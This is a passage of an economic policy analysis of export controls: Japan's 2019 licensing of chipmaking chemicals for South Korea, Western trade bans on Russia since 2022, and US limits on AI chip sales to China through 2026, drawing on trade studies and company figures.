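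In a second, separate measure, Japan's cabinet decided on 2 August to remove South Korea from a list of 27 trusted countries, with effect from 28 August, according to CISTEC's *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019). CISTEC's *On the Revision to the Application of Export Controls Dated August 7* (2019) confirms that METI added no products to the original three that needed individual licences. Many Koreans had feared that thousands would need them. Exporters lost the simplest kind of bulk licence, but companies with strict internal checks could use another that covered roughly the same goods.

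METI could now also require a licence for an unlisted product if it had specific reason to suspect military use or diversion, but Japan did not use this power. Haggard and Kim, in *Disrupting Supply Chains*, cite Korean estimates that the listed and unlisted goods the controls could cover made up about half of all Korean imports from Japan.

### Trade before and after July 2019

Makioka and Zhang compared Japan's exports of each restricted chemical to South Korea with its exports of similar chemicals to South Korea and with its exports of the same chemical to other countries. This helps separate the effect of the licences from that of events such as the pandemic. They found that exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by 96.8 percent in the third quarter of 2019 and were still well below the expected level in 2021. They found no clear effect on the other two chemicals.

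The economist Younghoon Kim (2024), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, tracked Korean imports using more detailed customs categories. In the table, 100 is the average monthly value of imports from Japan between January 2018 and June 2019. The photoresist shares exclude imports from Belgium.

| Chemical | Imports from Japan, July 2019 | Average, July 2019 to December 2020 | Japan's share of imports before | Japan's share after |
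|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 17 | 12 | 43% | 11% |
| Photoresist | 192 | 110 | 94% | 94% |
| Fluorinated polyimide (broad category) | 109 | 83 | 45% | 40% |

Kim writes that Japan never enforced any restriction. He attributes the fall in hydrogen fluoride imports to Korean companies changing suppliers because importing from Japan had become more expensive and complicated. This poorly explains the first two months. According to CISTEC, the first reported licence to send hydrogen fluoride to South Korea came only on 29 August, and Goodman, Kim and VerWey recorded almost no imports from Japan that month. Haggard and Kim add that Japan did not approve the liquid form until mid-November, which they describe as effectively blocking it for more than four months. Even when a licence is eventually approved, the factory goes without the chemical while it waits.

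Kim's explanation fits the later period better. By the end of November, Japan had approved exports of all three chemicals, but Korean buyers still bought far less Japanese hydrogen fluoride than before.

By contrast, Korean companies nearly doubled their imports of photoresist in July. The licences covered only a tiny part of the category, so most of this was stockpiling of products they could still buy freely. They could not stockpile photoresist for long, because it keeps for only three to six months. Kim also found surges in imports of phosphoric acid and other chemicals that Japan had not restricted, and concluded that Korean companies feared Japan would extend the controls.

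### Why the chemicals behaved differently

Kim built a model to explain the contrast. A company that fears a ban buys extra from Japan while it can, but one that faces more paperwork looks for another supplier. In the model, the choice depends largely on how much of the chemical already comes from Japan. Companies stockpile when Japan's share is very high and switch when it is lower. The model reproduces the general pattern even when Kim assumes all three chemicals are equally easy to replace.

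However, the model also assumes that Japan was equally likely to deny imports in all three customs categories. The licences in fact covered nearly all high-purity hydrogen fluoride but hardly any photoresist, and this uneven coverage alone could account for much of the difference.

The chemicals also differed in how many companies could make them. Producing crude hydrogen fluoride is fairly simple, and China does most of it. Purifying it is much harder, and traces of other elements can ruin a chip. Japan made less than 5 percent of the world's hydrogen fluoride but, according to press reports, 70 percent of the kind used for etching. But Taiwan had its own production, and a Korean company, Foosung, was already supplying Samsung and SK Hynix. The main obstacle for a new supplier was passing each chipmaker's tests.

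EUV photoresist had far fewer makers. Suppliers adapt the formula to each customer's process, which can take months. Goodman, Kim and VerWey found that DuPont and Germany's Merck had both stopped developing EUV resists and would need several years to catch up. Inpria, an American start-up, had an alternative based on tin oxide, but chipmakers would have had to test it from scratch. Patents may also have kept other companies out, though none of these studies examined patents.

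Samsung turned instead to a factory in Belgium that Japan's JSR owned jointly with the research centre IMEC. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold in the third quarter of 2019. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests that Samsung was buying expensive EUV resist there. Makioka and Zhang consider this a successful substitution. Kim is more doubtful, because Japan's exports of photoresist to Belgium rose at the same time, so some of the material may still have come from Japan by way of Belgium.

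Either way, Japan's licensing of direct exports to South Korea did not prevent the sale, and a Japanese company kept part of the business. The American foreign direct product rule is partly meant to close this kind of gap.

### Korean chip production and domestic suppliers

South Korea seems to have lost little or no chip production. Haggard and Kim found no statistically significant change in the profitability of its chip sector between the third quarters of 2018 and 2019. Profitability is a rough test, since the memory market was in a slump and a small loss of output might not show up in profits. Makioka and Zhang found that the quantity of chips exported fell in the last quarter of 2019, but could not tell whether the licensing or the slump was the cause. Neither study measured output at Samsung or SK Hynix. A year after the measures began, the Korean press reported no serious harm, as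 in Asia Business Daily's *No Major Damage Reported*.

Makioka and Zhang also estimate that Korean imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Germany fell by more than 97 percent in the third quarter of 2019. They suggest that companies postponed purchases because they lacked the chemicals, which would imply more disruption. But a lack of chemicals is unlikely to explain a fall this large. Chipmakers order these machines long in advance, a few large deliveries can greatly change a quarter's total, and the slump was another reason to postpone purchases.

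Korean chemical companies expanded quickly. In January 2020 the government announced that one of them, Soulbrain, could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chipmaking, and by September Samsung had begun using Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its manufacturing. Kim's figures imply that South Korea's total imports in his category, including those from China, fell by about half over 18 months. If chip production held up, domestic supply probably filled much of the gap. Makioka and Zhang, who used a broader category, found little change in total imports but an increase in imports from Taiwan and the United States.

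The Korean government raised its budget for materials and components from 827 billion won in 2019 to 2.1 trillion won (about $1.75 billion) in 2020. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026), in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, studied how listed companies responded to Japan's controls. Those able to make the restricted materials expanded production capacity and sales but not research, and there was no evidence that subsidies increased research. It seems that these companies already had much of the necessary technology, and that Japan's licensing gave Korean chipmakers a reason to buy from them.

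### Losses for Japanese suppliers

Shares in Stella Chemifa, a Japanese producer of hydrogen fluoride, fell 16 percent between 1 July and 7 August 2019. Haggard and Kim also report a 20 percent fall for Morita Holdings, but this appears to be a maker of fire engines rather than Morita Chemical Industries, the hydrogen fluoride producer. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may differ from a company's later losses.

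Makioka and Zhang looked at the accounts of Morita Chemical and three other Japanese chemical companies. The parent companies' sales fell by 2.6 percent in 2019, 2.3 percent in 2020 and 10.3 percent in 2021. Sales at their Korean subsidiaries were 56 percent higher on average in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018. These figures are consistent with Japanese companies moving production to South Korea to keep their customers there, but they don't prove that the licences caused either change, because the companies have other products and the pandemic began in 2020.

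Some of those customers became competitors. ENF Technology, a Korean company that had bought hydrogen fluoride from Morita Chemical, invested heavily in new plant after 2019. Japan's total hydrogen fluoride exports did not fall significantly, so its producers may have found buyers elsewhere, but their Korean sales had still not recovered in 2021. As with American satellite parts, customers stayed away even though the government was approving most sales.

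### The reversal in 2023

Japan never said it aimed to slow Korean chipmaking, so South Korea's steady production does not show that the control failed. METI granted the first photoresist licence within five weeks. A government determined to stop Korean factories could have refused every application, and developing new suppliers of EUV resist would have taken years. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a chipmaking country would cope with a lasting ban on a chemical it cannot replace.

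The measure is also hard to judge by Japan's stated aim, because trade figures cannot show whether fewer chemicals reached military users. South Korea made no quick concession on the labour rulings, if that was what Japan wanted. It removed Japan from its own list of trusted countries, announced that it would end a military intelligence-sharing agreement, and filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization.

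In March 2023 the two countries' leaders held their first summit in four years and agreed to restore normal trade. Global Trade Alert's *Japan* dates the end of the three-chemical licensing to 15 March. Kim dates the official lifting of the controls to June, which probably refers to South Korea's return to the trusted list. Some photoresist exporters had regained access to bulk licences in December 2019, but hydrogen fluoride exports had required individual licences for more than three and a half years.

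## Western controls on chips and industrial goods for Russia since 2022

After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and other governments stopped their companies from selling Russia advanced chips, electronics, aircraft parts and other technology. South Korea and Taiwan also took part, but China did not. The coalition included most of the leading makers of chips and precision machinery.

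The EU said it wanted to weaken Russia's economic base, cut it off from critical technologies and limit its ability to wage war. These aims require different lists of restricted goods, because a government can try to stop missile production by restricting a few components but has to restrict much more to weaken a whole economy.

### From technology bans to industrial goods

Western governments had already restricted some exports after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, mainly to hold back its oil and gas industry in the long run. The 2022 bans went much further. In *Trade Sanctions* (2025), Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues compiled the ban lists of nine trading partners, counting the EU as one, and found about 72,000 banned combinations of product and exporting country. By July 2024 the bans covered trade that had made up 36 percent of Russia's prewar imports. Governments had introduced nearly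 two-thirds of the bans in the first few months.

The later additions were often ordinary industrial goods. In September 2022 the United States widened its rules and brought them closer to its allies' with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus Under the Export Administration* (2022). In June 2024 the Bureau added 522 of the roughly 5,000 six-digit customs codes to the goods that need a licence for Russia or Belarus, saying it wanted to undermine the two countries' industrial bases. Shearron's *Controls Against Russia and Belarus Strengthened* describes another expansion of 94 codes, which included lubricants and some chemicals and metals. For much of Russian industry the controls came close to being sector-wide, though the EU left out food, medicines and most ordinary consumer goods.

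Officials also picked out a small number of products for stricter enforcement. In July 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, working with the EU, Britain and Japan, published 38 codes for the products Russia most wanted for its weapons. It soon added seven more, including one for bearings used in heavy vehicles. The bureau's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024), issued in February 2024, contains 50 codes. It starts with integrated circuits and continues through radio and navigation parts, other electronics, bearings and optics to computer-controlled machine tools.

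The high-priority list identified which shipments exporters, banks and customs officers should examine most closely, and it left the wider bans in place. For the nine most sensitive codes, the bureau advised exporters to question their customers before a sale and gave them a sample form for the customer to sign, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted*.

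### How far imports fell

Egorov and colleagues used Russian customs records of individual shipments up to the end of 2023. Like Makioka and Zhang in their study of Japan's licences, they compared imports of a banned product with imports of the same product from countries that had not banned it, and with imports of other products from the country that had. Banned imports fell by an average of 62 percent relative to the others, and the fall had reached 78 percent by the last quarter of 2023.

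Russian buyers replaced about half of the lost imports through other countries. Imports of the same products from countries friendly to Russia, such as China, Turkey and Kazakhstan, rose by about 150 percent. Most of the increase was goods made in the countries that had banned them. Chinese and Turkish manufacturers supplied few additional substitutes. Total imports of sanctioned products ended up 27 percent lower than those of comparable unsanctioned products.

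That comparison would overstate the loss if Russian buyers had switched to similar unsanctioned products, but imports of unsanctioned products stayed roughly flat. The raw figures also show a fall of similar size. Monthly imports of sanctioned products fell from a pre-war peak of $24 billion to $14 billion in March 2022, then recovered to about $18 billion in 2023.

*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a quarterly study from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, adds up the value of high-priority goods that other countries reported selling to Russia, with figures up to 2025. That value fell by more than half and had not returned to its pre-war level. China's share rose from 25–30 percent before the war to about 75 percent.

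However, Egorov and colleagues found no significant fall in imports of the components that Ukrainian military intelligence has identified as critical to Russian weapons. The value of those imports rose relative to other goods. The sharp declines were in products that mattered less to the armed forces. The two lists of goods differ, which may explain part of the disagreement, but gaps in the data probably explain more of it. Sellers have reason to hide their trade with Russia, and the United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 percent of Russia's high-priority imports in 2023, publishes no product-level figures. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method undercounts.

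Russian customs records are therefore the better guide up to 2023, but they have since become much less complete. The Insider's *Covering their trail* found that the 2025 figures leave out 180 categories of high-tech goods. Without that data, nobody outside the Russian government can now measure the trade in full.

### Chips by way of Hong Kong

Before the war, Russia bought most of its high-priority chips from the Netherlands, spending about $20 million a month in 2021. These purchases jumped to $63 million in December 2021, which suggests that Russian buyers were stockpiling. Dutch sales stopped soon after the invasion. Hong Kong became the largest source, but according to its own export figures, it barely replaced what the Dutch alone had supplied. Risinger and colleagues think some of these chips are Western ones that traders resell at a markup.

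Leaked Russian records show a larger trade. Russia imported chips worth $502 million in the first half of 2023, or about $84 million a month, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Imports $500M in Foreign-Made Microchips So Far in 2023* (2023). Of the 25 biggest importers, 11 directly supplied the defence industry. Bloomberg put imports of American and European chips in 2023 at more than $1 billion, according to the Georgian broadcaster Rustavi 2. These totals may include chips outside the high-priority codes, but they suggest that exporters' figures miss much of the trade.

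Chips are easy to reroute because they are small and distributors sell them in huge numbers. The coalition sells so many to China and Hong Kong that an extra shipment for Russia does not stand out in the totals. Pressure on banks has worked better where the trade was new and easy to see. Russia's imports from India of items such as electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras rose from at most about $10 million a month in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. They fell to $7 million by September, after the US Treasury reportedly warned Indian banks in July that handling payments for such goods could expose them to sanctions.

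Russia's government also encourages companies to import Western goods without the trademark owner's permission. This trade, which includes consumer products such as Apple phones, fell 45 percent from a year earlier to $20.9 billion in the first 11 months of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026). Tighter enforcement could explain the drop, but so could weaker demand or a switch to Chinese brands.

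### Machine tools from China

Before the war, Russia bought almost all its imported computer-controlled machine tools from coalition countries. Chinese makers have since taken over this market, and machine tools are the only group on the high-priority list for which Russian imports have increased. In the second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found that by 2025 Russia was paying almost four times as much for Chinese machine tools as China's other customers. The increase in imports is measured in dollars, so part of it reflects higher prices, and the number of machines may have grown little.

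Russia found suppliers of bearings and optical parts in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand as well as China. Kazakhstan and Thailand have stopped reporting recent trade figures, and the true decline was probably small. Many countries make or resell these goods, so the coalition had less power over them than over advanced chips.

### Higher prices or less of the product

An export control can deny the target a product or raise the price it pays. Both do damage, but a factory that pays four times the usual price for a lathe can still make missile parts with it. Higher prices slow arms production only if the budget runs short, and the Russian government has prioritized spending on weapons.

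For the high-priority list as a whole, Russia paid China about 300 percent more than China's other customers did in 2025. But the premium Russia paid across all its suppliers, measured against average world prices, was below 50 percent for most of the war and seems to have fallen recently. Both figures can be correct. If China normally sold a part at a third of the world price, a Russian buyer paying four times China's usual price would pay only a third more than the world average. Russia also paid other suppliers little or nothing extra for two of the largest groups of electronics.

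The controls probably account for only part of the 300 percent. In 2021, Russia already paid China more than other customers did, perhaps because it ordered better models or smaller quantities. The premium did not jump when Washington threatened foreign banks with sanctions in December 2023. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about causes, and their results depend a good deal on how they treat extreme prices. Egorov and colleagues found no unusual rise in the price per kilogram of sanctioned products, though buyers may have switched to cheaper and worse versions. But for weapons components, value rose more than weight, which suggests higher prices.

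Machine tools are the clearest example of a product that Russia still gets, but at a much higher price. For chips, exporters' figures point to a real shortage, while the leaked records suggest that weapons makers obtained most of what they needed. The clearest evidence that controls denied Russia goods comes from the much longer list of industrial goods. This does not prove that singling out 50 codes was a mistake, because governments published the first list only in July 2023 and the records end that December, which is too early to test it properly.

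### What Russian firms lost

Egorov and colleagues linked the customs records to company accounts to see whether Russian firms could make up for smaller imports by buying the same inputs at home. They compared firms that had imported soon-to-be-banned goods before the war with other firms in the same industry. The importers' revenue fell by about 14 percent relative to the others, and by about 20 percent in science and technology. The gap remained in 2023, so stockpiles and new suppliers had not fully made up for the lost imports.

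The losses also spread through supply chains, which can be traced in railway records of trade between Russian firms. A firm whose supplier had depended on banned imports suffered an additional loss more than half as large as the direct effect. Exposed firms won government contracts worth 31 percent less. After 2014, by contrast, the government compensated companies under sanctions with extra contracts. Firms that had ever held military contracts did about as badly as the rest.

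These estimates are less reliable than those for trade. Firms that bought from the West before 2022 probably also suffered more when Western companies left Russia and Russian banks lost access to international payments. Controlling for whether a firm imported at all removes only part of that problem. Revenue is also an indirect measure of weapons production, because an arms maker can cut its civilian lines and keep its military ones. Ukrainian authorities still regularly find Western components in Russian weapons.

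### Which products to ban

*On the Design of Effective Sanctions* (Hausmann, Schetter and Yildirim, 2024) presents a criterion for choosing which products to ban. It ranks about 5,000 products by how much Russia would lose if the coalition stopped selling them. A ban does more damage if Russia spends a lot on the product, if the coalition supplies most of it, if other countries' versions are poor substitutes, and if Russian factories cannot use a different input.

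The coalition's share matters most when it is already high. Economists often describe buyers as combining versions of a product from several countries, with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, that measures how easily one version replaces another. If suppliers with a share s of the market leave, the price index of the product rises to

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

times its old level. Each supplier contributes its market share, multiplied by its price change raised to the power 1 − σ. A ban makes the price infinite, and because σ is greater than 1, that supplier's contribution falls to zero. The remaining suppliers keep their old prices, so their contributions add up to 1 − s. Raising this sum to the power 1/(1 − σ) gives the formula. The index measures what a buyer would have to spend to be as well supplied as before, so it can rise even if no remaining seller changes its price.

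| Share of supply that leaves | Price index if σ = 2 | If σ = 3 | If σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |

With σ at 3, a coalition that controls half the supply raises the index by only about 40 percent. Increasing the coalition's share from 90 to 99 percent more than triples the index. A government therefore gains a lot from bringing in the last few suppliers, as Washington tried to do with chipmaking tools for China. Even a small leak also helps the target a lot. If the coalition controls 99 percent of supply but smugglers restore nine percentage points at the old price, the index drops from 10 to 3.2.

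The economy-wide loss grows more slowly than the index. It depends on the logarithm of the price rise, weighted by how much the country spends on the product, plus the square of that logarithm for inputs that factories cannot easily replace. Going from 90 to 99 percent in the middle column doubles the logarithm and quadruples its square.

### Evidence for both narrow and broad bans

In a working paper of the same title, Hausmann, Schetter and Yildirim (2023) compared their ranking with the EU and US lists of October 2022. Officials had tended to choose products that Russia imported in large amounts. Otherwise, the lists were not systematically related to the criterion, and more than half of the restricted products were on only one of them. Officials also favoured machinery and other long-lasting equipment. Restricting these products does less damage at first because factories can keep using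 what they already own.

The three economists then estimated Russia's loss under several alternatives. The table gives the working paper's figures as a percentage of Russian welfare, which here means roughly what the country can afford to consume.

| Policy | Russia's loss |
|---|---|
| EU and US lists of October 2022 | 0.5% |
| Those lists, plus the top-ranked products banned by the whole coalition | 0.7% |
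| US list adopted by the whole coalition | 0.8% |
| EU list adopted by the whole coalition | 0.9% |
| Only the top-ranked products, banned by the whole coalition | 1.2% |
| The same approach, with 50 percent more trade banned | 1.7% |

The policies with losses of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2 percent all ban the same value of exports, about 45 percent of what the coalition sold to Russia. Better coordination and targeting account for the increase from 0.7 to 1.2 percent, a gain of about 60 percent in the working paper and about 80 percent in the published version, at little or no extra cost to the coalition. This supports the case for targeted controls, since a well-chosen list does far more damage than a poorly chosen one of the same size.

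Supporters of sector-wide controls can also cite the paper, because the largest loss in its table comes from banning more trade. Banning 50 percent more trade raises Russia's loss by about 40 percent, so the additional products are nearly as damaging per dollar of trade as the top-ranked ones.

The broad controls also cost the coalition little. Hausmann and colleagues estimate that Russia typically loses about 100 times as much as the countries imposing the bans, relative to the size of their economies. The EU supplied 40 percent of Russia's imports before the war but sent less than 2 percent of its own exports there. The Baltic states, which traded more with Russia, lose about a tenth as much as Russia relative to the size of their economies. In dollars, Russia's losses are roughly two to more than five times the coalition's in the working paper, a much narrower gap because the coalition's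 combined economy is so much larger. None of these estimates includes retaliation, such as cutting off gas.

The model also leaves out smuggling, which Egorov and colleagues found on a large scale, so actual losses from a given ban are probably smaller than it estimates. But it assumes that the remaining suppliers do not raise their prices, and Chinese machine-tool makers seem to have done so, which would make losses larger.

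The criterion measures welfare, which is a bigger limitation for military purposes. The top 20 products in the working paper's ranking include cars, medicines, food flavourings and a category that covers bee-keeping equipment, but no integrated circuits. A cheap chip that a missile cannot work without ranks low because Russia spends little on it. Hausmann and colleagues say that judging the effect on the war would require a detailed study of what the arms industry buys and where its bottlenecks are.

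## US controls on AI chips for China since 2022

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the processors used to train and run AI models. It has since rewritten the technical limits, restricted a chip that met them, and licensed sales of another with almost seven times as much computing power.

### Chips designed to fit under the limit

The controls rate a chip by total processing performance (TPP), its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip when it came out in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

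312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its rating is 4,992 at either precision (624 × 8 or 312 × 16). A manufacturer therefore cannot lower the rating by quoting the speed at a different precision. The limit in October 2022 was 4,800, just below the A100's rating.

A chip with a performance score above 4,800 needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of processors that constantly share results, so slow links leave processors idle. The A100 met the bandwidth condition because its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

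Nvidia made versions of its chips for China with the same processing power but slower links. The A800 had the same TPP as the A100 but links of 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100, whose TPP is about 15,800. *Where the Chips Fall*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concluded that American officials had put too much weight on interconnect speed. Manufacturers could understate the speed or let customers adjust it after the sale, and developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

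In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the interconnect test, so the A800 and H800 now required export licenses. The A800 had been on sale for about eleven months. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit, she would "control it the very next day".

To stop designers from dividing a powerful processor into several weaker ones, the department also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres and has a density of about 19. If Nvidia cut it into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the old limit, but its density would still be about 19.

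The new rule kept the limit of 4,800 for chips of any density and added lower ones for denser chips. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more needed a licence if their density was at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of 1,600 or more needed one if it was at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fitted under both:

148 × 16 = 2,368, and 2,368 / 814 = 2.9

The table compares the six chips, using Nvidia's published specifications.

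| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | about 2,000 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19 | below 600 | 3,350 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
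| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licensing since January 2026 |

The H20 was a much better chip for running models than one would expect from its TPP. It has only 15 percent of the H100's computing power, but its memory is faster. A language model writes one token, or fragment of a word, at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, an H20 can read them about 57 times a second (4,000 gigabytes per second / 70 gigabytes) and an H100 about 48 times (3,350 / 70). With a single user, the H20 could therefore write slightly faster. Computing power matters more in a commercial service, which answers many users with each reading of the memory, and training also needs a great deal of it.

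### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the US government used a letter to require a licence for exports to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the published rule. Manufacturers could therefore no longer assume that a chip below the stated limits would remain free of restrictions. Nvidia told investors that the licence requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect speed. The government had already restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

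The administration changed course within months. In July it assured Nvidia that it would grant H20 licences, and in August it began issuing them. Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from its AI chip sales in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter to July.

In August 2025, the Chinese government told domestic companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, citing security concerns, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Nvidia, which had promised customers about 700,000 H20s, then halted production, leaving unfinished chips at an American packaging company.

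### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was a full-strength chip that American companies also used, with the same computing power as the H100 but faster memory. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had backed the decision. Eastland (2025) reported in *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance* that the aim was to take customers from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, by selling China a chip that was no longer the best.

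The administration justified the sale partly by pointing out that the H200 was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest chips. This reasoning was close to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had discarded in 2022, under which the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits, although the company had asked to sell those as well, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

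The US government also wanted 25 percent of the proceeds. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so officials made the fee an import duty. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, TSMC makes the chips and sends them to the United States for inspection, where the government collects the duty before Nvidia exports them to China.

The duty has much the same economic effect as the export tax that Alekseev and Lin recommend for dual-use goods. If the government values military advantage three times as much as household consumption, their formula gives a tax of 25 percent, using their illustrative figures for chips and an elasticity of 2. But a duty either raises the H200's price or reduces Nvidia's profit on it, and both are drawbacks if the purpose is to win customers from Huawei.

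### The licensing rule of January 2026

The following month, the Commerce Department put the policy into a rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the rule, officials would judge applications case by case instead of presuming denial if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies.

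The chip also had to be on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot use this route for another product designed for China. Shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sent to customers for use in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment, and the Chinese buyer must prevent unauthorised customers from using the chips remotely.

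Officials kept the presumption of denial for chips sent to China from third countries, so a seller that wanted case-by-case review had to ship the chips through the United States. They also kept the presumption for Chinese companies' facilities abroad. On paper, a Chinese company could therefore get an H200 more easily for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Malaysia.

The conditions on American supply protect American customers well, but the volume cap only weakly limits China's computing power. The cap rises with American purchases, and half of the American supply of a popular chip can still be a great many chips.

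### How few H200s reached China

The Chinese government limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips more than US controls did. By May 2026, Washington had approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which wanted them to use Chinese chips. Chinese officials also reportedly worried that chips passing through American territory might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

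The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of the chips the US allowed each company had to stay outside mainland China. Over the next few months, several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Two unnamed people told CNA that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

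The figure of 600,000 stockpiled chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that H200 sales to customers based in China were less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion, in the quarter to July 2026. In the next quarter, licensed sales to China of all Hopper chips, the H200's generation, came to $2.4 billion. If the two quarters' sales included the whole stockpile, Nvidia would have earned at most about $5,500 a chip. By CNA's figures, an eight-chip server cost roughly $300,000 in China in late 2025, or more than $37,000 a chip. At that price, they would amount to roughly 90,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stockpile as sold, customers may have paid through companies outside China, or the figure of 600,000 may be wrong.

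On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) noted that the company gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Chinese companies can still buy less powerful Nvidia products that comply with the limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards by October 2026, with a total list price of more than $35 billion, according to Reuters reporting cited by CNA. They also rent stronger chips abroad. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that the US government was moving to restrict this practice in November 2026.

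Smugglers probably brought more advanced chips into China than the licensed trade did. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that they moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. CSIS cites press investigations that found individual orders worth more than $100 million, some for complete servers. By late October 2026, traders in mainland China were offering servers with Blackwell chips for more than 20 million yuan, or about $3 million.

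Huang had publicly denied that such diversion was happening. In December 2026, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, he acknowledged to members of Congress that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules. Meeks added that Huang did not specifically say the chips were Nvidia's (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026).

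### What the controls cost American companies

Nvidia's clearest loss came from the H20 restriction. Nvidia (2025) reported in May that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue, before the licence requirement took effect. It could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. Adding the charge to the lost sales would count some of the loss twice, because much of the charge was the cost of chips that Nvidia would otherwise have sold.

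Losing H20 sales to China was unusually costly because Nvidia had designed the chip mainly for that market and had few other customers for it, whereas the H200 also sells elsewhere. In August 2026 Kress told investors that customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's growth doubling the following year, but that Nvidia expected only about 70 percent growth because it could not get enough supply. She also said that Hopper sales were lowering the company's profit margin. While supply is short, losing sales of a chip to China frees some of Nvidia's production capacity for other customers, who may pay more for newer products.

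Nvidia has grown quickly while earning little from AI chip sales to China. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports record data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Total revenue was $115.8 billion, of which licensed Hopper sales to China made up 2 percent. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no data-centre processor sales in China.

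The controls may still have cost Nvidia revenue. In 2025 Huang put China's entire AI market, which Nvidia would have had to share, at $50 billion a year. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that the H200 could earn $10 billion a year there if Beijing accepted it. Beijing did not, so it is unclear how much of the lost revenue Washington caused. Sales figures by country do not resolve this, because they are based on where customers are billed. Fortune (2025) reported that quarterly revenue billed to China fell from $3.7 billion to $2.8 billion in a year, while revenue billed to Singapore rose 80 percent. According to Nvidia, American companies accounted for nearly all of the restricted data-centre products billed to Singapore.

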